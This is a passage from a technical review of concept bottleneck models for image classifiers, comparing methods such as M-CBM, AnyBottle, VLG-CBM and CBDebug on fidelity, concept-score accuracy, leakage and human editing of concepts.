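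GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images, then names each pattern. It receives ten images that activate the pattern strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Five of the non-activating images closely resemble the activating ones, so the name has to capture what distinguishes the two groups. The instructions rule out class names. After merging near-identical names, De Santis and colleagues had 2,648 concepts for ImageNet, 278 for birds and 73 for skin lesions.

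GPT-4.1 examines up to 1,000 images per concept and marks the concept as present or absent in each. A new layer learns to predict these marks from the frozen features. Its predictions replace the pattern activations as concept scores, because a pattern's name is only a guess about what it detects. A sparse class head then learns from the true class labels. The original network therefore provides the concepts but doesn't determine their final scores or weights.

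This makes the names more reliable but connects the new layer less closely to the original network. Suppose one pattern in that network responds to both snow and white fur, and GPT-4.1 names it "snow". The new layer will learn to detect what GPT-4.1 labels as snow. The weight from "snow" to "husky" then describes the effect of snow in the bottleneck, while the original network still uses the pattern that mixes snow and white fur.

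To compare bottlenecks fairly, the paper limits how many concepts a prediction may depend on. At the strictest setting, five concepts on average account for at least 95% of the total absolute contributions to a class's logit. The table gives accuracy in per cent at this setting.

| Dataset | Original network | Label-free bottleneck | M-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 76.67 | 58.08 | 73.70 |
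| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 79.37 | 61.44 | 72.75 |
| ImageNet | 76.15 | 62.20 | 72.18 |

M-CBM's advantage over the label-free bottleneck suggests that concepts from the network's own features are more useful than a language model's guesses, although GPT-4.1's labels may also contribute. De Santis and colleagues ask whether such models can serve as interpretable approximations of the original networks. These figures show that M-CBM classifies well, but not that it closely approximates the original network.

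In one example, the bottleneck misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction. This explains the bottleneck's mistake, but it would explain the original ResNet-50 only if that network had made the same mistake for the same reason.

### AnyBottle: concepts chosen by a teacher

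AnyBottle, Stammer and colleagues' method for building small bottlenecks, also takes its patterns from a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a teacher model to guide which patterns it selects. The image experiments had no deployed model to explain. Their teacher is a two-layer network on the same frozen features, which stands in for an existing classifier.

In each round, they use least squares to predict the teacher's outputs from the patterns chosen so far. Let R be the table of what this prediction misses, with one row per image and one column per class, and let p_j list the activations of candidate pattern j over the same images. The candidate's score is

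‖p_jᵀ R‖ / ‖p_j‖

which is high when the pattern is active on the images where the prediction misses in a consistent way. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, one round added a toothed-chain pattern that helped to recognise chainsaws, and a later one added small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

With the teacher's guidance, the bottlenecks needed fewer concepts than with random selection (145 on average, compared with 231) and came closer to the teacher's accuracy (0.4 points short, compared with 2.1). On skin lesions, the shortfall was 2.2 points with guidance and 11.7 without.

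But the teacher only helps to choose the concepts. The final head learns from the true labels, and nothing in its training penalises it for disagreeing with the teacher. On a flower dataset, the bottleneck was 1.1 points more accurate than the teacher. On sentences from medical abstracts, where the teacher was a language model answering a prompt, it was 15.9 points more accurate. It was therefore a poor copy of that teacher, since the two must have given different answers for at least 15.9% of the sentences, averaged over the classes.

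Stammer and colleagues warn that if a teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it. This is plausible for the choice of concepts, but the final head could give the shortcut more or less weight than the teacher does. They also track how much of the variation in the teacher's outputs the chosen concepts explain. This comes closer to measuring copying than accuracy does, but it describes the least-squares prediction, not the final head.

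### Decoding the original weights into words

An analyst can get a rough description of the original weights without a bottleneck. Moayeri and colleagues treat a class's weight vector, such as w_zebra, as if it were the features of an image, and use their alignment map to move it into CLIP's space. They then caption it with ZeroCap, which uses a CLIP vector to steer the language model GPT-2. The caption begins with "Image of a", and GPT-2 adds a single word.

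Paid workers judged the words decoded from the heads of three ImageNet classifiers. They saw a collage of images from a class and the decoded word, and said whether the word was relevant. They accepted 95.14% of the words for a ResNet-50, 94.48% for a Swin transformer and 92.18% for a transformer whose features were learned without labels.

These results show that a class's weights still indicate roughly the right subject after passing through the map and the language model. But the standard for relevance is lenient. "Dog" would presumably count as relevant for any of ImageNet's many dog breeds, and "snow" would count for huskies if the collage showed snow. A high relevance rate therefore doesn't show whether the network uses a proper cue or a shortcut. A single word also can't show how the network weighs several cues, which is the main attraction of a bottleneck.

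A weight vector is also an odd input for a map trained on image features, because a ResNet-50's weights are often negative and its features never are. Multiplying w_k by the covariance matrix of the features would give the direction in which features vary as the class's logit rises. Pahde and colleagues call this direction the pattern corresponding to the weight vector, and it should be a more natural input for the map.

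### Why equal accuracy is not enough

In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, half show huskies and half show other dogs. Forty of the huskies and ten of the other dogs stand in snow, and the rest stand on grass. Network A labels a photograph "husky" whenever it detects snow. Network B uses the dogs' ears and is right for 80% of the dogs in each group, whatever the background. Both networks label 80 of the 100 photographs correctly.

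| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of A and B | 80% and 80% |
| Same answer on all photographs | 68% |
| Same answer where A is wrong | 20% |
| Accuracy if all huskies stand on grass and all other dogs in snow | 0% for A, 80% for B |

An explanation of B would be useless to someone responsible for A. Real models can differ in the same way. EZPC was only about five points less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet, but its predictions differed from CLIP's on more than a quarter of the images.

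The simplest test of a copy is how often it predicts the same class as the original network on held-out images. Comparing the two models' probabilities is a stricter test, since they can choose the same class with very different confidence. For U-F²-CBM, computing the training loss on held-out images would make this comparison.

Agreement between the bottleneck and the original network should be measured separately on the images the original gets wrong. Two accurate models agree on most images because both are right, so a shared wrong answer is better evidence that they use the same cues. People are also most likely to ask for an explanation when the network has made a mistake, and if the bottleneck classifies that image correctly, its concept scores can't explain the error.

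Shifted data can reveal differences between the copy and the original network that do not appear on ordinary test images. For example, photographs of huskies indoors, away from their usual background, show whether the copy fails on the same images as the original.

The last test changes a concept and compares how the two models respond. An analyst can add snow to a photograph and record how far the "husky" logit moves in each model, relative to the logits of other classes. A quicker version compares the original head's concept sensitivity, w_k · v, with the bottleneck's response to the same step along v. Overwriting a concept score inside the bottleneck can't replace these comparisons, because the original network has no such score.

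All three papers compare accuracies, but none reports how often the bottleneck and the original network agree on individual images, on the original's mistakes or on shifted data. Sammani and colleagues changed concepts, but only inside the bottleneck. In a test with ten ImageNet classes and five concepts for each, setting the five concepts of an image's class to zero cut the accuracy of the ResNet-50's bottleneck from 96.8% to 76.0%. This shows that the bottleneck uses those concepts, and the skin-lesion example from De Santis and colleagues shows the same for a single image. Stammer and colleagues compare the regions that the teacher and the bottleneck rely on, but they do so to choose concepts, not to test the finished model.

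The missing comparisons would take little computation, because each bottleneck uses the same frozen features as the model it is supposed to copy. An analyst can run both heads on the stored features and count how often their predictions match. The count needs a baseline, because two networks that are each right on 97% of images must agree on at least 94% of them, whatever cues they use. A suitable baseline is an ordinary head trained on the same features and the true labels, without access to the original's outputs. If the bottleneck agrees with the original no more often than this head does, the attempt to copy has not improved the match.

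## Whether a concept score means what its name says

Even a bottleneck that agreed with the original network on every image could give the wrong reasons. The name "red beak" is the phrase entered into a text encoder, and no later step tests whether the score measures red beaks. A photograph of a cardinal may score high on "red beak" because the bird's beak is red, or because CLIP recognises a cardinal and associates cardinals with red beaks.

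When a bottleneck has this kind of error, the misnamed score still affects the prediction, but it measures something other than beaks. In a gradient explanation, the wrong name is on a direction. The cardinal logit does rise along the "red beak" vector, but the vector may point towards cardinals in general, and the network may ignore beaks.

### Scores that come from the class

In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested which of these CLIP does by comparing photographs of the same class. They chose a part that belongs to the class, such as a fox's tail, and collected images that show it and images that don't. They also collected images from a class without the part. The failure rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which images without the part had a higher average CLIP score than images with it.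 A score that ignored the part would fail about half the time.

| Dataset | Part present | Part absent, same class | Class without the part | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments (MonumAI) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

On birds, changing the class lowered the score by almost three points, while removing the part from view didn't lower it. The test is somewhat unfair to CLIP because images that lack a part are more often close-ups, which, according to Kazmierczak and colleagues, raises the scores of those images. Still, the results suggest caution about the AUROC of 0.8 on RIVAL10's attributes. The test images come from only ten classes, so a score that depended only on whether the image showed a truck would do well on "wheels".

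Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a remedy called CHILI. In CLIP's vision transformer, the image vector is approximately a sum of contributions, one for each pair of image patch and attention head (a component that mixes information from different patches). The CLIP score splits up in the same way, so every head has a heatmap for the phrase. They compare these heatmaps with outlines of the concept in a set of annotated images, and heads whose heatmaps overlap well with the outlines get more weight in the new score.

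CHILI raised the AUROC for separating images with the part from images of the same class without it. The AUROC rose from 0.550 to 0.587 on monuments, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on birds. These values are still close to chance, perhaps partly because each head has a single weight for the whole image, so patches far from the part still count. Bottlenecks built on the new concept scores lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The method needs outlines, which take more work than the concept labels that text was supposed to replace.

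Models trained on human concept labels have a similar problem. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made saliency maps for bottlenecks trained on the bird attributes. The map for wing pattern covered the entire bird, and none of their saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg color". They suspect that saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks, but the labels could also be responsible. Every bird of a species had the same attribute labels, so the network could learn "wing pattern" from anything that identifies the species. Similarly, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that chest x-ray models trained on class-level concept labels had very similar saliency maps for all concepts.

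A map that highlights the correct part can mislead too. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) warns that the same region may also determine the scores of other concepts, and that a user who looks at only one map won't notice this.

### Leakage

A score can track its concept and still carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose CLIP gives zebras about 0.7 for "hooved" and horses about 0.6. Both animals have hooves, so neither score is wrong. But a class head can use a threshold of 0.65 to tell them apart, and someone reading its weight on "hooved" might then conclude that hooves distinguish zebras from horses.

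In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested an extreme case, predicting whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no, and a classifier given the true answers could only guess. They first trained the concept network without the odd-or-even labels, then trained a second network to predict odd or even from its two scores. The second network reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

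The information comes from the size of the scores. Even when the answer is "no", a concept network outputs a probability that depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". In this experiment, the probabilities roughly followed the main direction in which the digit images varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Leakage gets worse when a needed concept is missing. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true. A bottleneck with only two of the concepts, trained jointly with its class head, reached an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the true values of those two concepts. The bottleneck had encoded the missing concept in its scores for the other two, each of which predicted it with an AUROC of about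 0.75.

Margeloiu and colleagues found the same problem on the knee x-rays. They trained bottlenecks with one clinical concept each and compared them with models that received that concept's true value. The jointly trained bottlenecks predicted the grade with errors between 0.44 and 0.50, while the models given true values had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. A predicted concept can be more informative about the grade than its true value only if it contains other information. Bottlenecks that learned the concept before the grade had errors much closer to those of the models given true values. Most text-based bottlenecks also fix their concept scores before training the class head, so the digit experiment is more relevant to them.

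The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a bottleneck with deliberately uninformative concepts had high accuracy with graded scores but close to 50% with rounded ones. Rounding works less well with many concepts, because even twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million patterns. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

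Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, 2026) instead add a training penalty on the information that the concept scores contain about the image. In bird classification, this raised the class accuracy of a jointly trained bottleneck from 70.8% to 72.7%, and they report substantially less leakage. Their bottlenecks were trained on human concept labels, which keep each score tied to its concept while the penalty removes information. If CLIP's scores were the training target, the penalty could not separate correct associations from mistaken ones.

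Gradient explanations have no class head trained on concept scores, so no part of them is trained to use leaked information, but the concept vector can still contain it. In the digit experiment, a vector fitted to the "is 4" scores would partly follow the main direction in which digits vary. A network's logit for "odd" could then be sensitive to "is 4" for reasons unrelated to whether the digit is a 4.

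### High accuracy from random concepts

With enough concepts, their meaning stops mattering for accuracy. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove this for random concept vectors. They take k random directions in a feature space of d dimensions, and measure how closely a linear head on the k scores can imitate a linear head w on the features themselves. The expected squared error is at most

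λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where λ is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, 1,024 random concepts halve this limit and 2,048 bring it to zero, because that many random directions almost certainly span the whole space. High accuracy with a large concept bank is therefore no evidence that the names are right.

Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing bottlenecks at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the head. Their standard setting is five, which is few enough for a person to read.

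They also built VLG-CBM, a bottleneck with a different source of concept labels. A language model lists visual features for each class, and Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts phrases, draws a box around each of those features it finds in the training images. The method discards phrases the detector never finds, which removes many non-visual concepts, and trains a layer to predict the rest from a network's features. Some training images are cropped to a box so that the layer learns to recognise a part without its surroundings. The table shows accuracy in per cent at an NEC of five.

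| Features and dataset | Random concepts | Label-free bottleneck | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CLIP, birds | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| ResNet-18, birds | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |

Limiting the number of concepts greatly lowers accuracy with random concepts in most rows, as intended. But in the last row, random concepts beat the label-free bottleneck by 15 points and come within seven of VLG-CBM. The ResNet-18 had already learned to separate these bird species. Also, NEC limits how many concepts the head uses for each class but not how many it can choose from. The random layer offered 512 directions, so there are almost 300 billion ways to choose five for a class.

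Testing at a low NEC can even favour models with leakage. If each "concept" simply identified one class, a bottleneck could be fully accurate with a single concept per class. VLG-CBM's training labels partly encode the class, because the detector only looks for features listed for the image's own class. If "black wings" is listed for crows but not for another black-winged bird, the labels mark it present on crows and absent on the other bird. The layer then learns a mixture of wing colour and species. Srivastava and colleagues present the method as more faithful to the image, and its boxes probably help, but part of its accuracy may come from this use of class labels.

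NEC is more convincing as a check on short explanations. Many papers show only the top five concepts of a head that uses far more. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in trained bird-classification heads, 49% of the label-free bottleneck's predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, as expected, since its head already had about five weights per class.

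### Making accuracy depend on the concepts

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested meaningless phrases in place of random vectors, using one list of random letter strings and another of words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. Bottlenecks with a linear concept layer and a linear head reached over 85% on ImageNet-100 with either list. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem, since two linear layers in a row amount to one. The concepts hardly restrict which logits the model can compute, but the logits are still sums of concept contributions, so the paper goes a little far in saying that the model bypasses its concepts.

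The proposed remedy is a concept layer with a nonlinear step in the middle, trained to reproduce a vision-language model's scores. With it, replacing relevant concepts with random strings cut accuracy on ImageNet-100 by roughly 25 points. The layer also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts, from 87.96% to 82.27%. Training the head to match both the true labels and the predictions of an ordinary linear classifier raised this to about 85.5%. The linear classifier itself reached 91.30%.

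The nonlinear step makes accuracy more sensitive to the concept list, but random strings still gave around 60% accuracy on a hundred classes, where guessing gives 1%. It also doesn't remove the underlying problem. If the text vectors of the random strings span the vision-language model's space, their scores together determine its whole image vector. A concept layer that reproduced those scores perfectly would pass all of that information to the head. Accuracy probably drops because the scores are hard to reproduce, so a better concept layer could make random strings work well again.

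Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to check a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, convert them to probabilities with softmax and compute the entropy. They assume that with a good list a few concepts stand out, which makes the entropy low. If all 100 concepts score equally, the entropy is 4.61, the maximum. With SAIL, a recent vision-language model, the entropy on ImageNet-100 was 3.66 for the relevant list, 4.50 for a list about Roman law and 4.57 for random strings.

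How well the metric separates relevant from irrelevant concept lists depends heavily on the model. With CLIP, the relevant list scored 4.479 on ImageNet-100 and the Roman law list scored 4.480, where lower is better. On birds, the Roman law list scored 4.422, better than the 4.456 for real bird attributes. Tapli and colleagues describe the metric as reliable across vision-language models, but these figures contradict that claim for CLIP, which most text-based bottlenecks use. The metric also scores whole lists, so a good value does not show that the "red beak" score tracks red beaks.

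### Labels from models and labels from people

A more direct test compares a model's concept labels with human ones. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. It uses computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, photographs of celebrities' faces, and the birds. Each cell gives precision, the share of the model's positive labels that are correct, then recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds.

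| Source of labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

No model was reliable on all three datasets. The figures for birds are also uncertain, because Srivastava and colleagues measured a precision of only about 0.72 for Grounding DINO on the same dataset, with a recall of 0.97 at their usual threshold. The two papers may have used different prompts or averaging methods.

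Poor concepts often did little harm to class predictions. On the shapes, the task was to spot a red pill-shaped object. The label-free bottleneck had an F1 score of 0.96 (1 is perfect), close to the 0.99 of a bottleneck trained on human labels. But for the concepts themselves, Debole and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.31 for the label-free bottleneck and 0.99 for the other. Since 0.31 is well below chance, they may have rescaled the measure, so the figures are safer for ranking these models than for comparing them with models in other papers.

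They also measure leakage. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. For the first concept, then the first two, and so on, they train one classifier on the true labels and another on the predicted scores. If the predicted scores do better, they must contain information that the true labels don't. The leakage score is the average of these advantages, counting any disadvantage as zero, scaled so that its maximum is 1.

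For predicting a celebrity's gender, leakage was 0.41 with human-labelled concepts, 0.53 for the label-free bottleneck and 0.92 for VLG-CBM. On birds, it was 0.10 with human-labelled concepts and 0.02 or less for all the model-labelled bottlenecks. The low figures on birds are weak evidence that leakage is absent, because the true attributes are enough to identify the species, which leaves predicted concept scores little room to do better. Inaccurate concept scores can also carry extra information and still predict the species less well than the true labels.

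*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) questions whether leakage needs to be removed, and Debole and colleagues note that it has made some models more robust when users correct their concepts. That may be a reason to tolerate leakage in a classifier, but it doesn't make the weight on "hooved" easier to interpret.

### Specialised images

CLIP did worst on the coloured shapes, although colours and shapes are among the things that captions mention most often. Debole and colleagues suggest that the computer-generated pictures were too unlike its training data. CLIP can therefore score even a common concept poorly when the images are unlike those it was trained on. In medicine, the terms and the images are often both rare in the training data of a general CLIP model, which may include few mentions of a "blue-whitish veil" and few of the close-up photographs that show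 one.

The usual substitute is a medical vision-language model such as BiomedCLIP. It is trained on medical vocabulary, but contrastive training still matches a whole image with a whole text. If reports on very ill patients often mention both a breathing tube and fluid in the lungs, the model can match images to reports without learning to distinguish the two. A bottleneck classifier could then count "breathing tube" toward its prediction for a patient who has none, and a gradient explanation could wrongly suggest that a network responding to fluid relies on tubes.

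Where doctors have not already labelled the concepts, a small labelled sample can at least be used to test the most important ones. The test should follow the design of Kazmierczak and colleagues and compare patients with the same diagnosis, some with a breathing tube and some without. For a bottleneck, the analyst checks whether the "breathing tube" score separates the two groups. For a gradient explanation, the analyst builds a second concept vector from images of the two groups. The class should be about as sensitive to this vector as to the text-defined one.

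With 50 images in each group, the AUROC of a score unrelated to the concept has a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.8 from chance, but not one of 0.55. The sample also has to include unusual cases. In the biased training set that Nicolson and colleagues constructed, every patient with atelectasis had a support device, so an analyst could not compare atelectasis patients with and without devices. The analyst would have to find atelectasis patients without devices elsewhere.

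## Correcting a model after a concept looks wrong

If a bottleneck gives a high "breathing tube" score to a patient who has no tube, a radiologist can lower the score and have the model recompute its diagnosis. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this a local intervention because it changes the result for one image. If the scores are right but tubes should not affect the diagnosis, a developer can set the concept's weight to zero, which is a global edit that applies to every image.

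A sensitivity ranking has no such controls. TextCAVs showed that a deliberately biased x-ray network linked a collapsed lung to support devices, but this finding did not change the network. Repairing it still requires new data, retraining or a change to its weights.

### Correcting the score for one image

When concept scores are probabilities, a user can correct a wrong score to 1 if the concept is present or 0 if it is absent. CLIP scores have no fixed values for present and absent. Suppose most training photographs score between 0.18 and 0.27 for "water", and the concept's weight for "ship" is 40. If a photograph without water wrongly scores 0.25, setting the score to 0 lowers the "ship" logit by 10, while the difference between the two ends of the usual range is only 3.6. Setting the score to 0.18, the low end of that range, lowers the logit by 2.8.

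*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind. It replaces an absent concept's score with the 5th percentile of that concept's training predictions, and a present concept's score with the 95th. The paper's models learn from human concept labels. With a large text bank, the rule would fail for rare concepts, because if only 1% of the training images show a hammock, the image at the 95th percentile probably doesn't show one.

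Correcting a single score may also leave related errors in place. A bird's breast and underparts often have the same colour, so a user who corrects one score should usually correct the other. Some bottlenecks do this automatically by modelling how the scores vary together. For two scores with a joint normal distribution, the rule is

change in s₂ = [cov(s₁, s₂) / var(s₁)] × change in s₁

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a lightweight way to add such dependencies to an already trained bottleneck. They note that modelling dependencies can improve performance, especially when users intervene. This should suit text banks, which contain many near-synonyms, but it also captures accidental correlations. If most huskies in the data stand in snow, lowering the "snow" score will lower the "fur" score too.

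### Adding and deleting phrases in Z-CBM

Z-CBM, the zero-shot bottleneck that rebuilds each image vector from phrases, lets a user delete a phrase or type in a new one at prediction time. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested both on bird photographs. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the phrases with the largest weights first, and slowly when they started with the smallest. This confirms that the predictions depend on the weighted phrases but, like the removal test for EZPC, it can't show that the phrases describe the bird correctly.

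The insertion test added randomly chosen true attributes of each bird to the phrases Z-CBM had selected, then refitted the weights. Accuracy rose with the number of attributes added.

This differs from a radiologist's correction because the user doesn't tell the model how strongly the attribute is present. The regression sets the weight, and it can give a true attribute a near-zero or negative weight. The second fit also used ordinary linear regression instead of the lasso. Without a penalty, even a false phrase can improve the fit to the image vector and bring the predictions closer to CLIP's. Adding an equal number of false attributes would show how much of the improvement came from the information the user supplied.

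### Editing a weight for all images

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested global edits on MetaShift, a dataset that groups photographs of each class by what else appears in them. In each of ten scenarios, the surroundings of one class changed between training and testing. In one, every table in the training photographs appeared with a dog, but no table in the test photographs did. The bottleneck used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with concept vectors made from example images.

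The experimenters knew which concept was misleading, so they pruned it by setting its weight for the affected class to zero. In a second version, they also scaled up the remaining positive weights so that the class's positive weights had the same sum as before. If "table" has weights of 2 on "dog", 1 on "legs" and 1 on "wood", pruning "dog" halves the total, so rescaling doubles the other two weights. Rescaling keeps the edited class from being at a disadvantage against unedited classes.

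| Edit | Bottleneck | Hybrid with residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.656 | 0.657 |
| Prune | 0.686 | 0.672 |
| Prune and rescale | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| Fine-tune on the test domain | 0.859 | 0.861 |

Pruning and rescaling together achieved nearly half the gain of fine-tuning, without using any images from the test domain. Rescaling produced most of their gain.

In practice, users have to identify the misleading concept themselves. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore asked 30 volunteers, mostly machine learning researchers and practitioners, to edit bottlenecks built from CLIP's features and text concepts from ConceptNet. In each of nine scenarios, the volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to prune, without seeing the model's accuracy. They pruned an average of 3.65 concepts per scenario and took about 34 seconds.

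| Edit | Bottleneck | Hybrid with residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.642 |
| Random pruning | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| Pruning by volunteers | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| Greedy pruning | 0.740 | 0.766 |
| Fine-tune on the test domain | 0.824 | 0.856 |

At each step, greedy pruning removes the concept whose removal most improves accuracy on the test domain. The volunteers did nearly as well without knowing that accuracy. Randomly pruning the same number of concepts lowered accuracy, so the volunteers' choices mattered. All 30 volunteers improved the model on average across the scenarios, but only eight improved it in every scenario. The figures cover only the class whose surroundings changed, so they don't show whether an edit made the model worse at recognising other classes.

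### Why the residual can keep a removed cue

In the ten controlled scenarios, editing helped the hybrid less than the plain bottleneck. The hybrid's residual predictor uses the raw features, which still contain information about the dog after a user has pruned the "dog" weight.

A concept's net effect in the hybrid is roughly W + r · c, where W is its bottleneck weight, c is its vector and r is the residual's weights. Pruning removes W and leaves r · c. If W was 2 and r · c is 0.5, the net effect falls from 2.5 to 0.5, so the hybrid still uses the concept at a fifth of its former strength. If r · c is −1.5, the net effect goes from 0.5 to −1.5, so the concept used to raise the class's score and now lowers it.

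How much of a cue the residual keeps depends on how it is trained. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit the residual after the bottleneck, so if the bottleneck already fully uses the dog, the residual is unlikely to learn it. This may be why the hybrid gained almost as much as the plain bottleneck in the user study (0.094, compared with 0.099).

A residual can also make correcting the concepts for a single image less effective. Marcou and colleagues trained bird classifiers with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes and added a residual of unnamed variables to supply the missing information. Correcting more concepts raised accuracy when the residual had 20 variables but hardly changed it when there were 500, because the model could then make its prediction without the concepts.

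In their remedy, the model learns how the unnamed variables vary with the concepts, so a correction changes both. Training also replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones and penalises the model if it still predicts the wrong class. The resulting model responded strongly to corrections even with 500 unnamed variables. With 20, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 68.2% to over 90%. However, the training requires true concept labels, which most text-based bottlenecks lack.

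### The attempt to reproduce the edits

Midavaine and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of global editing. In their MetaShift experiment, accuracy was 0.8637 before editing, 0.8639 after pruning and 0.8638 after pruning and rescaling. In their user study, accuracy fell from 0.822 to 0.733 after users pruned concepts, compared with 0.741 after random pruning and 0.747 after greedy pruning.

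The unedited models were far more accurate than the original ones, at 0.864 against 0.656 and 0.822 against 0.620. The change of surroundings had apparently reduced their accuracy only slightly, so there was little for an edit to correct. In the first experiment, pruning changed accuracy by only two images in 10,000, so the pruned weight was probably small or zero.

The feature extractor may explain part of this. The study's code page, *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* by the GitHub user dgcnz, gives a command that runs six scenarios on CLIP's ResNet-50, whose training images include many tables without dogs. The original experiment used ten scenarios and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. But the original user study also used CLIP's ResNet-50, so the second discrepancy needs another cause, such as different photographs or a different way of averaging accuracy. Midavaine and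 colleagues also report that the original work was missing some details and code.

The users' judgement is unlikely to be the main reason accuracy fell. Greedy pruning, which chooses concepts by their effect on test accuracy, lowered it almost as much as the users' pruning did. If the head had few misleading concepts, pruning three or four of the ten with the largest weights would mostly remove useful concepts.

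*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) later reported a similar result. When six people removed concepts from a CLIP-based post-hoc bottleneck trained on MetaShift, average accuracy fell from 92.9% to 89.0%. Pruning seems to help when a model relies heavily on a misleading concept and has good alternatives, so a developer should check every edit on photographs without the misleading cue.

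### Retraining after removing a concept

Enouen and Galhotra treat removal as only the first step. The model learned its remaining weights while the removed concept was available, so it may give useful concepts too little weight. Other concepts may also carry the same information as the removed one.

Both problems appeared on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background usually matches the bird. In one bottleneck, the top five concepts for waterbirds included "sea", "harbor" and "lake". After the background concepts were removed and the model was retrained on the same photographs, the top five included "beach" and "water". The background still helped the model predict the type of bird, and the text bank contained other words for the background.

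Their method, CBDebug, uses the scores of the removed concepts to change the training data. It trains a small classifier to distinguish the real pairs of concept scores and class labels from pairs in which the labels have been shuffled. If η is the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled data, the image receives the weight

u = η / (1 − η)

In the earlier example of 100 photographs, 40 of the 50 huskies and 10 of the 50 other dogs stand in snow, and the rest stand on grass. Shuffling the labels would put 25 dogs on average in each of the four combinations of label and background. A husky in snow therefore gets a weight of 25/40 = 0.625, and a husky on grass gets 25/10 = 2.5. With these weights, each group counts as 25 dogs, and snow no longer helps to identify a husky.

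CBDebug also mixes a picture of an unwanted concept into some of the images with low weights. For example, it may overlay bamboo on an image of a waterbird on water.

Enouen and Galhotra measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and background. They also tested PIP-Net, a network whose concepts are image patches learned during training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, based on the six human users' choices.

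| Correction | CLIP bottleneck, Waterbirds | CLIP bottleneck, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 84.5 | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Removal only | 13.9 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| Removal and reweighted retraining | 55.6 | 87.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Removal alone harmed the CLIP bottleneck but slightly improved PIP-Net. Enouen and Galhotra suspect the bottleneck did worse because it had learned to use only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, and so had fewer useful ones left.

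CBDebug doubled the bottleneck's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 51.9%, which is hardly better than guessing between two classes. The result also varied widely between editing sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Reweighting without the altered images did slightly better on this dataset.

The pattern was similar when a language model chose the concepts to remove. Removal alone cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 2.5%, and CBDebug raised it to 58.3%. On celebrity portraits, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

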